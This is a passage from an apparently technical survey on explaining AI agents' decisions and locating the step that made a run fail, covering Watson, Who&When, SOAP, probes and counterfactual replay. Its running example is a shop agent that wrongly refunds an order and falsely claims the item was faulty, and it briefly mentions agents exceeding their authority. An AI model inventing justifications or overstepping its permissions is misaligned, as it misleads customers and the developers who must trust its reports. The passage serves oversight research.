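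The household robot's trace avoided this ambiguity because it recorded which plan the interpreter had selected. To tell the two shop agents apart, someone would have to show them a page with a shorter limit and see which one still issued the refund.

Faithfulness to the trace is still useful. It is enough to expose the story about a faulty item, and a reviewer can verify it by following the pointers. It also helps to rule out causes. If the trace shows everything the model received, and that input did not include the item's condition, no report of a fault can have influenced the refund. But a bank that used this method to explain a loan refusal could truthfully report only which information its system had before it refused, unless it also tested which of that information affected the decision.

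### Reconstructing reasoning that the agent never wrote

Some traces contain no reasoning because the model answers or acts without writing any. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tries to fill in the missing reasoning after the run. It leaves the original agent unchanged and uses a second agent, the *surrogate*, to suggest how the first could have reached its answer. Asking the original agent to reason aloud would change its input and might change what it does.

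The surrogate uses the same language model and settings. Watson then works as follows:

1. It gives the surrogate the original input and output, and the surrogate writes reasoning that connects them. This requires a model trained to fill in missing text between a beginning and an end. With other models, Watson has the surrogate reason from the input alone and discards any attempt that reaches a different answer.
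2. It hides one part of the original input at a time, reruns the original agent and measures how much the probabilities of the words in its output change. A large change suggests that the hidden part was influential.
3. A language model acting as judge rejects reasoning that neglects the influential parts or dwells on those that made little difference.
4. Watson repeats this until it has enough acceptable attempts, at least ten in the experiments. Another language model then summarises what they have in common.

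In one example, the agent is asked which of three actions is morally wrong and picks taking credit for a colleague's project. That part of the input has an influence score of 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the white lie and 0.10 each for the instruction and helping a neighbour. Reasoning that focuses on the colleague's project passes the check.

Step 2 improves on reading the trace alone because it tests whether parts of the input affected the decision. In the refund run, hiding the policy page might make the refund much less likely, which would suggest that the agent had not simply approved every request. But the test doesn't show how the model used the page. The model might have compared 40 days with 60, or only reacted to the word "refund". Watson could produce a careful comparison of dates in both cases, since the judge checks only which parts of the input the reasoning emphasises. Vispute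 and Kadam's objection that different reasons can lead to the same action therefore still applies.

The procedure also cannot conclude that there was no good reason for an output. To explain the message about a faulty item, the surrogate would have to generate reasoning that led to that message, such as that customers who ask for refunds usually have a defective product. The judge might reject this, but Watson would then generate more attempts until enough of them passed.

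### Does reconstructed reasoning help?

Rombaut and colleagues first used Watson on two failures of AutoCodeRover, an agent that fixes software. In one of them, the bug report named the faulty method, but Watson's reconstructions never mentioned it. A developer added a hint to focus on that method, and the agent then found the right file. The example shows how a developer might use the reconstructions, but it doesn't show that the developer needed them, because the bug report already gave the method's name and the researchers did not compare the result with that of a developer working without Watson.

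The researchers also automated this process. A language model reviewed an agent's answer and wrote a hint, either with or without Watson's reasoning, and the agent tried again. They repeated this with three sets of 374 multiple-choice questions and both ways of generating the reasoning. Watson's reasoning changed the share of correct first attempts by −2.4 to +2.9 percentage points. AutoCodeRover found the right place to fix in 75 of 103 cases with the reasoning and 71 without it. OpenHands, another software agent, found it in 34 of 57 cases with the reasoning and 33 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Rombaut and colleagues describe them as trends.

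Better hints would not have proved that the reasoning was true, because a made-up account of a mistake can still draw attention to the right part of a problem.

Another experiment came closer to testing accuracy. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small language model, twice on each of 374 questions, once with written reasoning and once without. They then used Watson to reconstruct the reasoning behind the answer given without written reasoning. The two answers matched in 307 cases, and in 212 of those (69%) a language model judged the written and reconstructed reasoning to be equivalent.

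Rombaut and colleagues suggest that Watson may have come closer to the real process in the other 95 cases, since written reasoning is not always faithful either. That is possible, but Watson may also have been wrong. The two pieces of reasoning belong to separate runs, so they could differ even if both were accurate. Agreement between them is also inconclusive, because the same model generated both and could have produced the same plausible story twice. Watson's output is probably most useful to developers as a list of hypotheses to test.

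### Robots that explain themselves from their logs

Robots' logs are harder to turn into an explanation because they contain so much data. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot, tested in a simulated hospital, that produced one kind of position data almost 400 times a second. The paper's software first picks out important events, such as a new obstacle or a change of route, and rewrites them as short sentences. When a user asks a question, the software finds the most relevant sentences and passes them to Llama 2, a language model, which writes an answer. This technique is called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

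The steps before the language model determine much of the explanation. If the software lists an obstacle and then a change of route, the model can easily answer that the robot changed its route because of the obstacle. If the software misses the obstacle, the model may make up a cause. The same can happen if the search for relevant sentences returns the change of route but not the obstacle.

The researchers asked 16 questions six times in each of three situations and had GPT-4 compare the 288 responses with reference answers. Most responses were correct. The broadest question, about what had happened during navigation, initially scored below 65% in the hardest situation, where an obstacle blocked the only door to one of the robot's destinations.

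Only one of the 16 questions was about why the robot did something. The others were about facts such as how many destinations it had reached or how fast it was moving. The overall score is therefore better evidence that the system can look up facts than that it can explain decisions. The results of Vineis and colleagues are also a reason not to rely entirely on a language model's grades.

Making a robot's log harder to tamper with can also make it less complete. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues stored chained fingerprints of the robot's messages on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. When they computed a fingerprint for every tenth message, the recorder could not keep up and lost more than 30% of some of the most frequent kinds of message. When they computed one for every hundredth message, it lost less than 5%.

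In *Explaining Autonomy*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) also combined robot logs with retrieval and a language model, but asked technical users to rate the explanations in a questionnaire. Such ratings can show whether an explanation is clear and useful, but not whether it is true, unless the users also know what happened. In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga notes that language models often fail to give consistently good answers about robot logs, and tries to improve their answers with further training.

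A robot can also explain itself while it moves. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that guides a person to a destination. To avoid repeating itself, the system collects what the robot perceives over a short period, adds the next few points on its planned route and asks a language model to explain them. The time between explanations is

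Δt = N / f,

where N is the number of camera frames in each batch and f is the number of frames per second. With 30 frames at 15 per second, the person would hear an explanation every two seconds.

If a batch showed a chair on the left and a route that curved to the right, the language model would probably explain that the robot was avoiding the chair. That explanation is often likely to be correct, but it would be a guess, because the planned route shows only where the robot will go. The robot might be turning right simply because its destination is there. A confident explanation would require the planner's own data about which obstacle ruled out the straight route.

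*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) went further and explained agents using only their observed situations and actions. This makes the method suitable for agents controlled by neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. The method first learns a simplified representation of how the agent behaves, which a language model then uses to produce an explanation. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, people found the explanations as helpful as those of a human expert. Zhang and colleagues call their explanations "plausible", which seems the right word because an expert watching the same behaviour is also inferring the reasons for it, so matching the expert does not show that either explanation is correct.

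### Letting the language model do only the wording

A stricter approach is to work out the content of an explanation with logic and use a language model only to make it readable. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* for a robot that helps a person inspect the cases of computer drives. They wanted the robot to explain how one run of the task differed from another.

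The program records the cost, duration and number of tasks of each run, and works out which values are typical. It sorts the n values of a property from smallest to largest, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎, and looks for the narrowest range that contains a chosen share α of them. With k = ⌈αn⌉, this means finding the i that minimises

x₍ᵢ₊ₖ₋₁₎ − x₍ᵢ₎.

Suppose ten runs lasted 50, 51, 52, 52, 53, 53, 54, 55, 70 and 90 seconds, and α is 0.8. The narrowest range that contains eight of them is 50 to 55 seconds, so the two longest runs are atypical. A run counts as typical only if all three of its properties are typical.

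The program stores these conclusions as facts in an *ontology*, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate. It then retrieves the facts that distinguish two runs, and a language model turns them into a shorter and clearer explanation. A user can ask for another version if it is still too long or hard to follow.

The language model receives the comparison ready-made, so it has less to invent, but this also limits what the robot can explain. The facts might show that a run was atypical because it lasted 90 seconds, but they wouldn't show why it took so long unless someone had also represented the possible causes.

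The rewording can introduce errors too. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues warn that language models tend to produce fluent text that isn't based on the robot's knowledge. They measured how similar in meaning the new explanations were to the originals and found that the rewording preserved the content. But a sentence that called a run "cheaper" instead of "more expensive" might still score as quite similar, because almost everything else in it would be the same. It would be safer to match each statement in the final text to a stored fact, much as the pointers in an agent's structured report link it to its trace.

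## Finding the step that made a run fail

The customer may only want to know why the shop's agent issued the refund, but whoever maintains the agent needs to know which step to fix. Researchers call finding that step *failure attribution*. A person or program reads the transcript of a failed run and identifies the step where the decisive error occurred and the agent that took it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task for systems in which one agent acts at a time. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the action of agent i at step t, replace it with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adapt. Call the new run τ′(i, t). The candidates are

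C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0},

and the answer is the candidate with the smallest t.

In the refund run, the agent could have stopped the refund by opening the current policy at step 3, writing "outside the window" at step 4 or refusing to pay at step 5. The rule picks step 3 because it is the earliest of the three.

The definition refers to a corrected run that usually doesn't exist. Rerunning the agent could produce one, but the people who label these benchmarks have mostly had to judge what would have happened by reading the record of the failed run.

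### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Captain-Agent generated 126 of the systems, one for each question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other system is the hand-designed Magentic-One, whose 58 runs have up to 130 steps. Papers report the two groups separately, as the *algorithm-generated* and *hand-crafted* splits.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. Before the discussion, pairs of experts disagreed on 9–50% of the uncertain cases. The experts labelled the runs carefully, but they could reasonably have chosen different labels for some of them.

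The researchers then tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o to find the error:

- **Whole log:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops as soon as it finds a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

The table averages the published accuracy over both splits, with and without the correct answer to the original question in the prompt.

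| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's main results, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the step that caused the failure, come from different methods. When the model read the whole log at once, it had enough context to compare the agents, but it located the step less often than a random choice would. It located the step more often when it read the log one step at a time, although it then had to judge each step before seeing its consequences.

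Combining the two methods raised step accuracy on the hand-crafted split to 12.3%. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. This used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once. On the longest runs, all three original methods scored close to zero.

Even inaccurate diagnoses can save some work. In 43% of the hand-crafted runs, the whole-log method chose a step no more than five away from the labelled error, which could help a developer decide roughly where to start reading. All three methods, like the experts, attributed the most decisive errors to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent. A developer deciding which agent to improve could use that result without relying on the diagnosis of any particular run.

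### TRAIL and runs with several errors

TRAIL, which Deshpande and colleagues released in 2025, requires a model to list the errors in a trace, with the location and category of each, rather than identify a single step. The traces come from agents that answered general questions or fixed software. The model's list is compared with the errors that annotators found, so a model can find a real error and still lose credit for putting it in the wrong category or missing others.

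The best model in the original evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11% on the measure that requires both the location and category to be correct. The tasks are too different to compare this score directly with the similar early Who&When step scores. A TRAIL-style list would suit a developer who wants to fix everything that went wrong. For the refund run, it could include the false story about a faulty item, which a search for the decisive step would leave out.

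### Training a model to trace errors

Who&When has too few labelled runs to train a large model. AgenTracer, from another research group, deals with this by producing labelled failures automatically:

1. For runs that failed, a program replaces actions with corrected ones and replays the run to find a correction that leads to success.
2. For runs that succeeded, the program inserts a fault at a chosen step. If the run now fails, the program already knows where the error is.
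3. An 8-billion-parameter language model trains on these examples by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct attributions.

The trained model found 37.3% of the labelled steps on the algorithm-generated split of Who&When and 20.7% on the hand-crafted split. It outperformed some much larger models that had no special training. Its training labels follow the definition of a decisive error more closely than labels assigned by reading alone. However, faults that a program inserts may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own.

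### Comparing repeated runs

FAMAS looks for actions that occur more often in failed runs than in successful ones. It runs the same task repeatedly, groups equivalent actions together and gives each a suspicion score. The idea comes from software testing, where a common formula is the Ochiai score:

score(a) = f / √(F × (f + p)).

Here f is the number of failed runs that contain action a, p is the number of successful runs that contain it, and F is the total number of failed runs. FAMAS uses a more complex formula that also accounts for how agents and actions recur within runs, but this simpler one is enough to show how the comparison works.

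Suppose the shop tests its refund agent ten times on the 40-day-old order, and the agent wrongly issues a refund in five runs.

| Action | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ochiai score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the order | 5 | 5 | 5/√50 = 0.71 |
| Open the outdated policy | 5 | 1 | 5/√30 = 0.91 |
| Issue the refund | 5 | 0 | 5/√25 = 1.00 |

The score correctly ranks opening the outdated policy page above the order lookup, which happens in every run. But issuing the refund scores highest because it occurs in every failed run and no successful one, even though it is the harmful result of the earlier error. Opening the outdated page scores lower because the agent also did so in one successful run, where it presumably noticed the page's date. A developer would still have to work out which of the two suspicious actions led to the other.

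Repeated runs also need a safe test environment, so that the shop doesn't send five more real refunds while finding out why it sent the first.

### Searching backwards from the error

Causal graphs try to separate an error from its consequences by following the connections between steps. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describes one such system, which is unrelated to the logging framework of the same name. It works as follows:

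1. It turns each action into a node and draws three kinds of edge. These connect consecutive actions by the same agent, a sent message to its receipt, and an action that produces data to one that uses them.
2. It starts at the node where the error became visible and follows the edges backwards to collect possible causes.
3. It ranks the candidates with a weighted sum, score(v) = Σ wₖFₖ(v), where each F is a group of features. Position in the run has a weight of 0.70 and the structure of the graph 0.20. The text of the step, the flow between agents and stated confidence share the remaining 0.10.

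The search could exclude steps unconnected to the refund. It needs no language model at this stage and takes 0.12 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 seconds for a GPT-4 analysis.

Wang reports that AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of 550 synthetic failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. But AgentTrace reached 87.3% using only its position features. The program that generated the failures put 60% of the faults in steps 2 or 3, and AgentTrace's weights were tuned on 50 examples from the same program. AgentTrace may therefore have mostly learned where this program tends to put faults.

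Wang replies that early planning mistakes often shape everything after them, so the importance of position is not purely an artefact. That is plausible, but a benchmark whose designer chose the positions cannot test it. It is also unclear how position could contribute so much to the published formula's results. The formula averages a step's position with its reverse, and after rescaling the two always add up to the same amount. In a simple chain of steps, the other two position features would cancel as well.

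CHIEF, another graph method, uses a language model to build a hierarchical causal graph from the log, then works backwards to assess whether a different action would have changed the outcome. Its results depend heavily on the model used. On the hand-crafted split of Who&When, separate evaluations found step accuracy of 24.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 3.4% with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model.

### Passing suspicion back to earlier steps

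A method can also estimate the connections between steps without building an explicit graph. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the observation that later steps often look worse than the original mistake. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong link may then produce a string of failed searches and retries, and a method that scores each step separately is likely to choose one of those instead of the click.

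Their method, SOAP, has an open-weight model read the run and takes its *activations*, the numbers computed inside a neural network as it processes an input. It compares each step's activations with patterns from a collection of failed runs. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so a step that fits the patterns poorly gets a high base score S. SOAP then uses the model's *attention weights*, which roughly measure how much the processing of one passage draws on another, to estimate how strongly a later step t depends on an earlier step i. The final score is

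S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γ × (Σ wᵢₜSₜ) / (Σ wᵢₜ),

where the sums cover all later steps, w is the dependency and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a run consists of a policy search, a refund and a confirmation, with base scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The refund initially looks most suspicious. It depends entirely on the search (w = 1), while the confirmation depends mostly on the refund (0.9) and slightly on the search (0.1). With γ = 1, the search gains (1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3) / 1.1 ≈ 0.57 and ends with 1.07. The refund gains 0.3 and ends with 0.9, so SOAP would now rank the search as most suspicious.

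SOAP doesn't need labelled steps to build its reference patterns, but the researchers used labels on a fifth of each dataset to choose settings such as γ. The model that reads the run may also differ from the agent that produced it. In that case, the attention weights show how the reading model connects the steps, which may not match how the agent used them.

### Scores in 2026

The table shows how often current methods find the exact labelled step on Who&When. The direct-prompting scores for the larger models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The scores for ReCast, CHIEF and GPT-5.6 Luna come from the *ReCast* paper (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). ReCast trains a small network to recognise decisive errors from a larger model's activations, without changing the larger model.

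| Method | Model that reads the run | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Direct prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8% | 24.1% |
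| Step by step | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Best 2025 prompt, without the correct answer | GPT-4o | 16.6% | 8.8% |

Accuracy has improved a great deal since 2025, but the best methods still miss the labelled step in almost half of the short runs and about three fifths of the long ones. SOAP and ReCast, using small open models, perform roughly as well as direct prompting of the strongest commercial models.

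The order within the table means less. The direct-prompting percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the hand-crafted split by one run. SOAP's test sets were about the same size, while ReCast's included nearly the whole benchmark.

The ranking also changes on TraceElephant, a benchmark of fuller traces by Chen and colleagues. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the step that caused the failure in 35.7% of the benchmark's Captain-Agent runs and 23.2% of its Magentic-One runs. With the older GPT-4o, ErrorProbe, which has one language model propose a diagnosis and another verify it, found the step in 28.3% of the Magentic-One runs.

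Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor from several of the original researchers. ReCast scored 91.4% on 1,251 of its text-based runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.6% when it read step by step. But Jin and colleagues had trained ReCast on other runs from the same benchmark. The runs must also have been short, since a random choice was right about a quarter of the time. The 91.4% is therefore weak evidence of how well ReCast would diagnose a long run from an unfamiliar system. ReCast's 33.3% on the hand-crafted split of Who&When, after training on different data, is probably a better guide.

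Prompts can also raise scores for reasons that have little to do with a method's main idea. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues have a model list suspicious steps, then give it the whole log again with those steps highlighted. With GPT-4o, this raised step accuracy on the algorithm-generated split from 13.5% to 32.5%. But highlighting randomly chosen steps raised it to 31.7%, so having the model select the steps added only 0.8 points. The 13.5% baseline is identical to the figure Zhang and colleagues published, which suggests that Sun and colleagues copied it rather than rerunning the test under their own conditions.

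On the hand-crafted split, the choice of hints did matter. Random hints gave 14.8%, while hints from the model's own guesses gave 25.9%. Adding two rules, which flagged agents that exceeded their authority or repeated commands, raised this to 27.8%.

### What a rule can achieve without reading

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how far a program could get by always naming the first, middle or last step. They recommend reporting a method's gain over the best of these rules,

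L = Acc(f) − A_pos,

where Acc(f) is the method's accuracy and A_pos is the accuracy of the best position rule. To avoid an unfair advantage, they choose the rule on half of the runs and test it on the other half.

Always naming the first step as the one that made the run fail is correct 15.9% of the time on the algorithm-generated split of Who&When, and always naming the last step is correct 12% of the time on the hand-crafted split. The best original method scored only 8.8% on the hand-crafted split when it wasn't given the correct answer, which is worse than always naming the last step. Current methods do clearly better. SOAP scores about 32 percentage points above the first-step rule on the algorithm-generated split and about 22 above the last-step rule on the hand-crafted split, although the test sets were not identical.

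A step's position matters far more when agents fail by giving up. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents on τ-bench, where a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop and the final state of a database determines success. In three groups of runs where most agents stopped too early, choosing the last step as the cause of failure was correct 67–96% of the time. On the shop tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, this rule scored 96%, while the researchers' method, which used the agent's activations, scored 12%.

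The way the steps were labelled explains much of this result. If no action had made the task impossible, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end of the run. GPT-4o tended to choose an earlier cause. Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model, also did poorly at first, finding 41% of the labelled steps in one set of airline runs. When the prompt explained the labelling rule, its accuracy rose to 85%, just below the 88% achieved by always naming the last step. Some of the answers first marked wrong were therefore reasonable under a different definition of the step that caused the failure.

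### Failures without a single cause

Naagarajan and Streif also checked how many failed τ-bench runs had a decisive step they could verify. They looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of the 596 runs (11.1%) had such a change.

The other failures still had causes. An agent that gave up could still have succeeded by continuing, so the step where it stopped may be decisive under the definition used for Who&When. Under the stricter test, a step counts only if it did damage that the agent could no longer undo. How often failed runs contain such a step depends heavily on the task. With the same model, 36.4% of failed airline runs had one, compared with 2.3% of failed shop runs. On a newer set of telecoms tasks, which GPT-4.1 attempted, 87.4% of failed runs did.

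A run can also contain several mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81.1% of 143 TRAIL traces had more than one annotated error, with an average of four per trace. One error may still have been decisive, but it is harder to identify among several.

The original definition is ambiguous in such cases. Suppose the refund agent had used the wrong policy and then sent the money to the wrong customer's account. If the agent should have refused the refund, correcting the policy search would be enough, because no payment would follow. But if the order had been eligible for a partial refund, the agent could have made independent mistakes about the amount and the account. Correcting only one would still leave a failed run, so there would be no decisive step. Zhang and colleagues allow later actions to be adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that includes fixing the second mistake, the first mistake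 is always the decisive step.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *Diagnosing with Insights* that Who&When often labels the first possible mistake, even though a capable agent may recover from it. Their system, AgentScope, builds a graph of the agent's reasoning and actions, then has a language model check the graph against rules, for example that a tool call should match the purpose stated in the previous step. AgentScope keeps every violation as a candidate and chooses the one whose consequences best explain the failure, even if it isn't the earliest.

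To get clearer labels, Bi and colleagues made successful runs fail by inserting faults. Each failure then has a known cause, but the runs lack the overlapping mistakes that make natural failures difficult to diagnose. A method that does well on these runs may still struggle when a run contains several mistakes.

A diagnostic method can give developers a ranked list of suspicious steps instead of choosing one. ReCast's top five included the labelled step in 78.0% of TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs, while its first choice was the labelled step in 35.7%. But a random choice was right 12.6% of the time on those runs, which suggests that they typically had about eight steps, so a list of five would cover more than half of such a run. Shortlists are more useful for long runs, where they save much more reading.

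### Inside the diagnosing model

Poor answers do not necessarily mean that a model has failed to process the relevant information. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) tested this on seven small open-weight models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers had each model read the Who&When runs and recorded its activations at the end of every step. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that scores each step as

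s(x) = w · x̂ + b,

where x̂ contains the standardised activations, and w and b are learned from labelled runs. The probe names the step with the highest score.

The probes found the labelled step more often than the models' own answers, for every model on both splits. With Qwen 7B on the algorithm-generated split, the best prompt found 14.3% of the steps and the probe found 47.6%, close to what GPT-5.6 Sol achieved when prompted. On the hand-crafted split, the best prompt found 7.1% and the probe found 28.6%.

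The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap" and tried to close it with a technique they call *grafting*. It uses *attention heads*, the parts of a model that determine how information moves between passages:

1. On labelled training runs, the researchers find up to five heads whose attention most often falls on the step that caused the failure. These are the *locator heads*.
2. They find up to five *writer heads*, which contribute most to the step number that the model outputs.
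3. On a new run, each locator head votes for the step that receives most of its attention.
4. A program changes the values in the writer heads to make the winning step number more likely as the answer.

Grafting beat the best prompt on step accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and split, though the gain was sometimes small. Qwen 7B's accuracy rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on the algorithm-generated split, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on the hand-crafted one. The hand-crafted split has about 28 test runs, so the gain there amounts to correctly identifying the failing step in one more run.

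These results are good evidence that the activations contain useful information missing from the answers, but weaker evidence that the models had already worked out which step was to blame. The probes learned from labelled examples, which the prompts did not provide, so they could have picked up regularities in the benchmark, such as where experts tend to place the decisive error. The study did not compare the probes with rules that pick a step by its position. The simple rules of this kind that Naagarajan and Streif tested score well below 47.6%, but a probe could combine position with other clues, such as which agent is acting.

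The researchers also trained a separate probe at each of two places in every layer of each model. If they chose the best probe by its score on the test runs, luck would have inflated the results, especially on the small hand-crafted split.

Grafting has a similar limitation. It pushes the model towards whichever step the locator heads chose, so its accuracy mostly reflects how well those heads vote, and the researchers had selected them for voting correctly on labelled runs. The heads' success shows that attention can help to locate errors, but not that the model would have reached the same diagnosis without help. The researchers also did not test the larger commercial models, whose activations outsiders generally cannot access.

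### Correct diagnoses without enough evidence

A diagnosis that names the right step may still be a guess. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) measures this for agents that investigate database faults. Unlike a model that receives a finished transcript, these agents choose which tables, logs and queries to inspect, so the benchmark scores both the cause they name and the evidence they looked at.

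In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The fault lies several tables upstream, where the system applied the previous day's exchange rates. An agent that traces the problem would find this cause by inspecting the exchange rates, the converted payments and the revenue table. Another agent might look only at the dashboard and a log, and name the same cause by guessing.

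The score for evidence is

ER = |V ∩ π| / |π|,

where V is the set of items the agent inspected and π is the set of items on an accepted path from the fault to the symptom. A correct diagnosis counts as supported if ER is at least 0.5. In the example, the first agent scores 1. The paper gives the second agent ⅓, although neither the dashboard nor the log is on the listed path, so its score should apparently be 0. The diagnosis is unsupported either way.

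On average, seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of cases, and 18% of a model's correct diagnoses were unsupported. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, named the right cause in 68.8% of cases and had enough evidence in 58.6%.

All 75 unsupported correct answers came from cases with a visible failure, such as an error message. When the only symptom was a wrong value, all 105 correct diagnoses had enough support. An error message can reveal the cause, for example by naming the renamed column, so an agent may reasonably answer without opening every table in between. The measure also accepts only one path per case, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent could follow a sensible shorter route and still fall below the threshold. Some of the "unsupported" diagnoses may therefore have been sound.

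Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how much of the relevant evidence an agent inspected, not whether that evidence influenced its answer. The score can still be useful for training. When they rewarded a model for inspecting relevant evidence as well as for correct answers, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct diagnoses that had enough support rose from 83.7% to 94.6%.

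A model that diagnoses the refund run could similarly identify step 3 as the cause just because policy searches often go wrong. The shop could require the diagnosis to include the date on the page the agent opened and the current 30-day limit. A developer could then check both facts before changing the search, and rerun the agent with the current policy to see whether it still issues the refund.

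## Testing a suspected cause by rerunning the decision

Rerunning the agent with the current policy would test the diagnosis, which reading the trace cannot do. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. The paper cites a study of failed runs in which one supposed cause, agents failing to verify their work, was also common in successful runs.

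*Counterfactual replay* means restarting a recorded run from a chosen step with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. A tester would typically proceed as follows:

1. Choose an outcome to measure, such as whether the shop pays the refund.
2. Restore the run to a *checkpoint*, a saved state just before the suspected step.
3. Change one thing, such as the page that the policy search returns, and let the same agent continue.
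4. Repeat this several times, because the agent may act differently each time.
5. Restore the same checkpoint equally often with nothing changed, and compare how often each outcome occurs.

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, call the difference between the two success rates the *net gain* of a repair:

R = p(h, a′) − p(h, a),

where h is the history up to the checkpoint, a is the recorded action, a′ is its replacement and p is the probability that the run then succeeds. Without the second term, a tester would credit the repair with successes that the agent would have achieved anyway.

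Instead of correcting something, a tester can insert an error, replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length, or keep the words and change who appears to have written them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers moved a wrong claim between a model's own reasoning and a message from a user, a tool or memory. Moving the claim changed the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23–93 percentage points, although its wording stayed the same.

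### What the record must contain

A transcript is rarely enough to restart a run. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not restart runs from the published logs of the Who&When benchmark, which contained only the agents' messages. They had to run the tasks again and save the state at every step, including each agent's context and the web-browsing agent's history.

There are two main ways to restore a run. One is to save a complete snapshot at the checkpoint. The other is to start the system again from the beginning and feed it the recorded responses until it reaches the checkpoint. SymTrace, which Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *Repair or Resample?*, takes the second approach. It stores

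S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩,

where T is the task, s₀ the initial state, c the configuration, G a graph of which events depend on which, O the order of events, and R the requests to models and tools with their responses. During a replay, SymTrace compares each new request with the recorded one. If they match, it returns the recorded response, and if they differ, it stops. At the chosen step, it applies the change and lets the system run live.

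A restored state can look correct and still be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored five copies of each of 24 states, and the copies of each state always behaved identically to one another. But they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once they stored that position too, all 24 states matched the original run.

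A tester has to compare an unchanged replay with the original run, step by step. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, nor would checking the final grade, which was the same every time. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed runs from τ²-bench, a newer version of their customer-service benchmark, they used a simpler check, which required a replay of the complete run to reproduce the benchmark's own score. The airline tasks failed this check, so the researchers did not report results for them.

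The checkpoint also has to come before any damage the tester wants to undo. If the shop restored the run after step 5 and replaced the policy page in the agent's history, the agent would have read the 30-day limit, but the payment system would still show a refund. The agent might then behave strangely because its history no longer matched the state of the payment system.

### Causal Agent Replay

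Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a *structural causal model*, in which a mechanism produces each variable from earlier ones. This makes it possible to replace one variable and work out the rest again. A run is

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y],

where aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the result that the tool returns and y is a score for the outcome. The agent draws each action at random from π(· | sₖ), the language model's probabilities given sₖ, which contains its instructions, tool descriptions and message history.

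An *intervention*, written do(·), changes one of these variables. The agent then decides everything afterwards afresh. Causal Agent Replay, or CAR, offers five interventions:

- redraw the agent's action from the same model in the same state;
- force a particular action;
- replace a tool's result;
- edit the history;
- use a different model from that step onward.

To look for the step that caused a failure, CAR keeps the steps before k as recorded, redraws step k and lets the agent continue K times. It then compares the outcomes with the observed failure:

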